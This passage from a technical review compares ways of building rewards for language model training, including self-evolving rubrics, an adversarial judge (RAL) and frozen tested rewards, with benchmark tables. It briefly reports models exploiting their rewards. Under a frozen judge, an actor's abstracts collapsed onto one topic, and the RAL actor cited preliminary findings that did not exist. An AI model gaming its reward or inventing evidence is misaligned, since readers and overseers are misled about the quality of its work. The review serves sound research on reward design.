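Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, applied the same division to mathematics. In their RLCER system, one model solves problems and writes criteria for the reasoning, and a frozen verifier decides which criteria each solution meets. For solving a problem, the model receives 1 or −1 for its final answer, plus up to 1 for its reasoning.

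A criterion is valid only if, across several solutions to one problem, the correlation between meeting it and having the correct answer exceeds 0.2. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct. If three of the correct solutions and one of the incorrect ones check their result, the correlation is 0.5, so "checks its result" is a valid criterion. If all eight checked their result, the criterion would not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and would no longer be valid. The rubric writer is rewarded for the share of its criteria that are valid, which encourages it to replace those that have become too easy.

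Compared with training on final answers alone, RLCER raised the average over seven benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.3% for an 8B model and from 42.1% to 42.9% for a 4B model. The closest comparison to fixed rubrics is a version of RLCER that doesn't reward valid criteria. In that version, the criteria became easier for the actor to satisfy but no more informative. When valid criteria were rewarded, the correlation rose and the actor earned less for its reasoning but ended with higher accuracy.

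This shows saturation clearly, but it doesn't compare a changing rubric writer with a frozen one. The two roles share weights, so the writer kept changing with the actor even when it wasn't rewarded for improving. Sheng and colleagues also used known answers to decide which criteria were valid, and have not tested the method on open-ended tasks.

### How much the moving rubrics added

Li and colleagues provide the most direct test in which the rubrics serve as a reward. In one version, they trained the rubric writer first and then froze it while they trained the actor. The table compares this with EvoLM and with prompted rubrics:

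| Source of the rubrics | Average of 12 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| Trained on right and wrong questions, then frozen | 68.0 | 76.5 | 41.1 |
| Trained on answers with and without a rubric, then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM, trained throughout | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |

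EvoLM leads the frozen versions by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but it also used different pairs, which compare later answers with earlier ones and so require an actor that changes. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues ran an ablation in which they trained the writer throughout on the same kinds of pairs as the frozen versions. The average was 68.6 with both kinds, only 0.6 and 0.3 points above the frozen versions.

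Those leads are too small to be strong evidence. Replacing the frozen judge with models from 0.6B to 14B gave averages of 67.9, 69.3, 66.5, 67.1 and 69.0. These averages show no trend, which suggests that chance alone can move the average by a point or more.

The benefit also varied by benchmark. EvoLM's entire lead over the prompted rubrics comes from HumanEval+ and a second coding benchmark. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the twelve, both sets of prompted rubrics did better than EvoLM. RACE's eight benchmarks do not include AlpacaEval, so its results do not show whether changing the judge helps there.

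The actor trained with a frozen conventional reward model did far worse, averaging 59.7, even though the reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2. Li and colleagues attribute this to static criteria, but freezing is unlikely to be the main reason, because the prompted rubric writers never changed either and their actors scored 66.7 and 67.5. EvoLM's own rubric writer also remained useful when frozen after training, and its rubrics beat GPT-4.1's by about a point with each of two new actors.

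### A judge that learns under restraint

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained the whole judge instead of just the rubrics. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge reads a single answer and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer rather than one of the actor's. That probability is the actor's only reward. People or other models must supply the reference answers, but nobody ranks or scores the actor's answers.

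The judge's standard has to move because it depends on the actor. If the judge sees equal numbers of both kinds of answer, its best estimate is

$$D(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{actor}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the reference source and the actor produce answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose 10% of reference texts concern diabetes, but 90% of the actor's do. A text on diabetes then earns about 0.1. A topic that makes up 10% of the references but only 1% of the actor's output earns about 0.91. Repeating a successful formula thus lowers its reward, something a frozen judge cannot do.

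If the judge were updated at every step, it might learn to spot every generated answer and score them all near zero, leaving the actor no differences in score to learn from. In most experiments, the method therefore skips the judge's updates when its average accuracy exceeds 75%, for up to 50 steps in a row. In the final experiment, the judge also trains on the actor's older outputs, and the rewards come from a slowly changing average of the judge's weights.

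Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks with checkable answers and kept the checks out of training:

| Task | Actor | Trained on automatic checks | RAL, judge the same size as the actor | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Writing code to reach a target number | 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Finding a chemical formula | 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

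The first and third rows are accuracies, while the second is a score that includes some credit for well-formed answers that fail. With a larger judge, which a self-improvement loop doesn't have, RAL matched or beat training on the checks themselves, but it also trained for longer.

Another experiment compared RAL with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on writing abstracts for scientific papers. The references were all biomedical, but the actor's prompt did not mention this. Under the frozen judge, 125 of 128 final abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. RAL's actor learned to write biomedical abstracts, and its output stayed varied. The formula for $D$ would predict this difference, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the two judges also differed in other ways. Haiku compared two abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1,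 while RAL's judge was a different model that scored one abstract at a time on a continuous scale. Freezing RAL's judge partway through training would have been a cleaner test.

The reward in RAL cannot track quality over time. As the actor's answers approach the references, an ideal judge scores everything about 0.5, so the reward may stay flat while the answers improve greatly. Measuring progress therefore requires a fixed outside test. For grant abstracts, scientists tried to pick out the generated abstract from a pair and chose wrongly 55% of the time. Looking real is a limited goal, though, because the actor had only a title to work from and learned to cite preliminary findings that did not exist.

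### Testing a reward and then freezing it

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Engine* that a reward should instead stay fixed while an agent improves against it, because otherwise an apparent gain may come from a change in the standard. They address the weaknesses of a frozen judge by looking for them before using it.

For each task, language models write criteria and a check for each one. For a weekly report, a check might recalculate the completion rate from the original spreadsheet and record that the rate should be 78% but the report gives 92%. The system then tests its checks on examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other models label these examples without seeing the checks. A repair must fix at least one failure, keep every verdict that was already right, and leave no example undecided. The finished reward stays fixed for the round,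 and anything learned from using it can change only the next version.

The rule prevents a repair from undoing earlier ones, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it preserves agreement with a wrong label as firmly as with a right one.

They used the frozen rewards to revise an agent's work and choose among candidates. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on a set of office tasks and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the Claw-Eval benchmark. The extra attempts and many additional model calls also contributed to the gain. None of the comparisons used a reward that changed within a round, so they do not show that keeping the reward fixed caused the improvement.

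The agent's weights never changed either. A few revisions put much less pressure on a reward than a long reinforcement learning run, and it was during such a run that the frozen judge in the debate experiments failed. Anyone who uses this approach for training would have to decide how long a round can last. For rubrics, RACE gives a rough idea of the length. In the first half of its run, the actor trained for an average of 27.0 steps before saturated rewards triggered an update, and in the second half the average was 21.4. However, the system adjusted its thresholds to aim for 25 steps, so these averages partly reflect the target that Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose.
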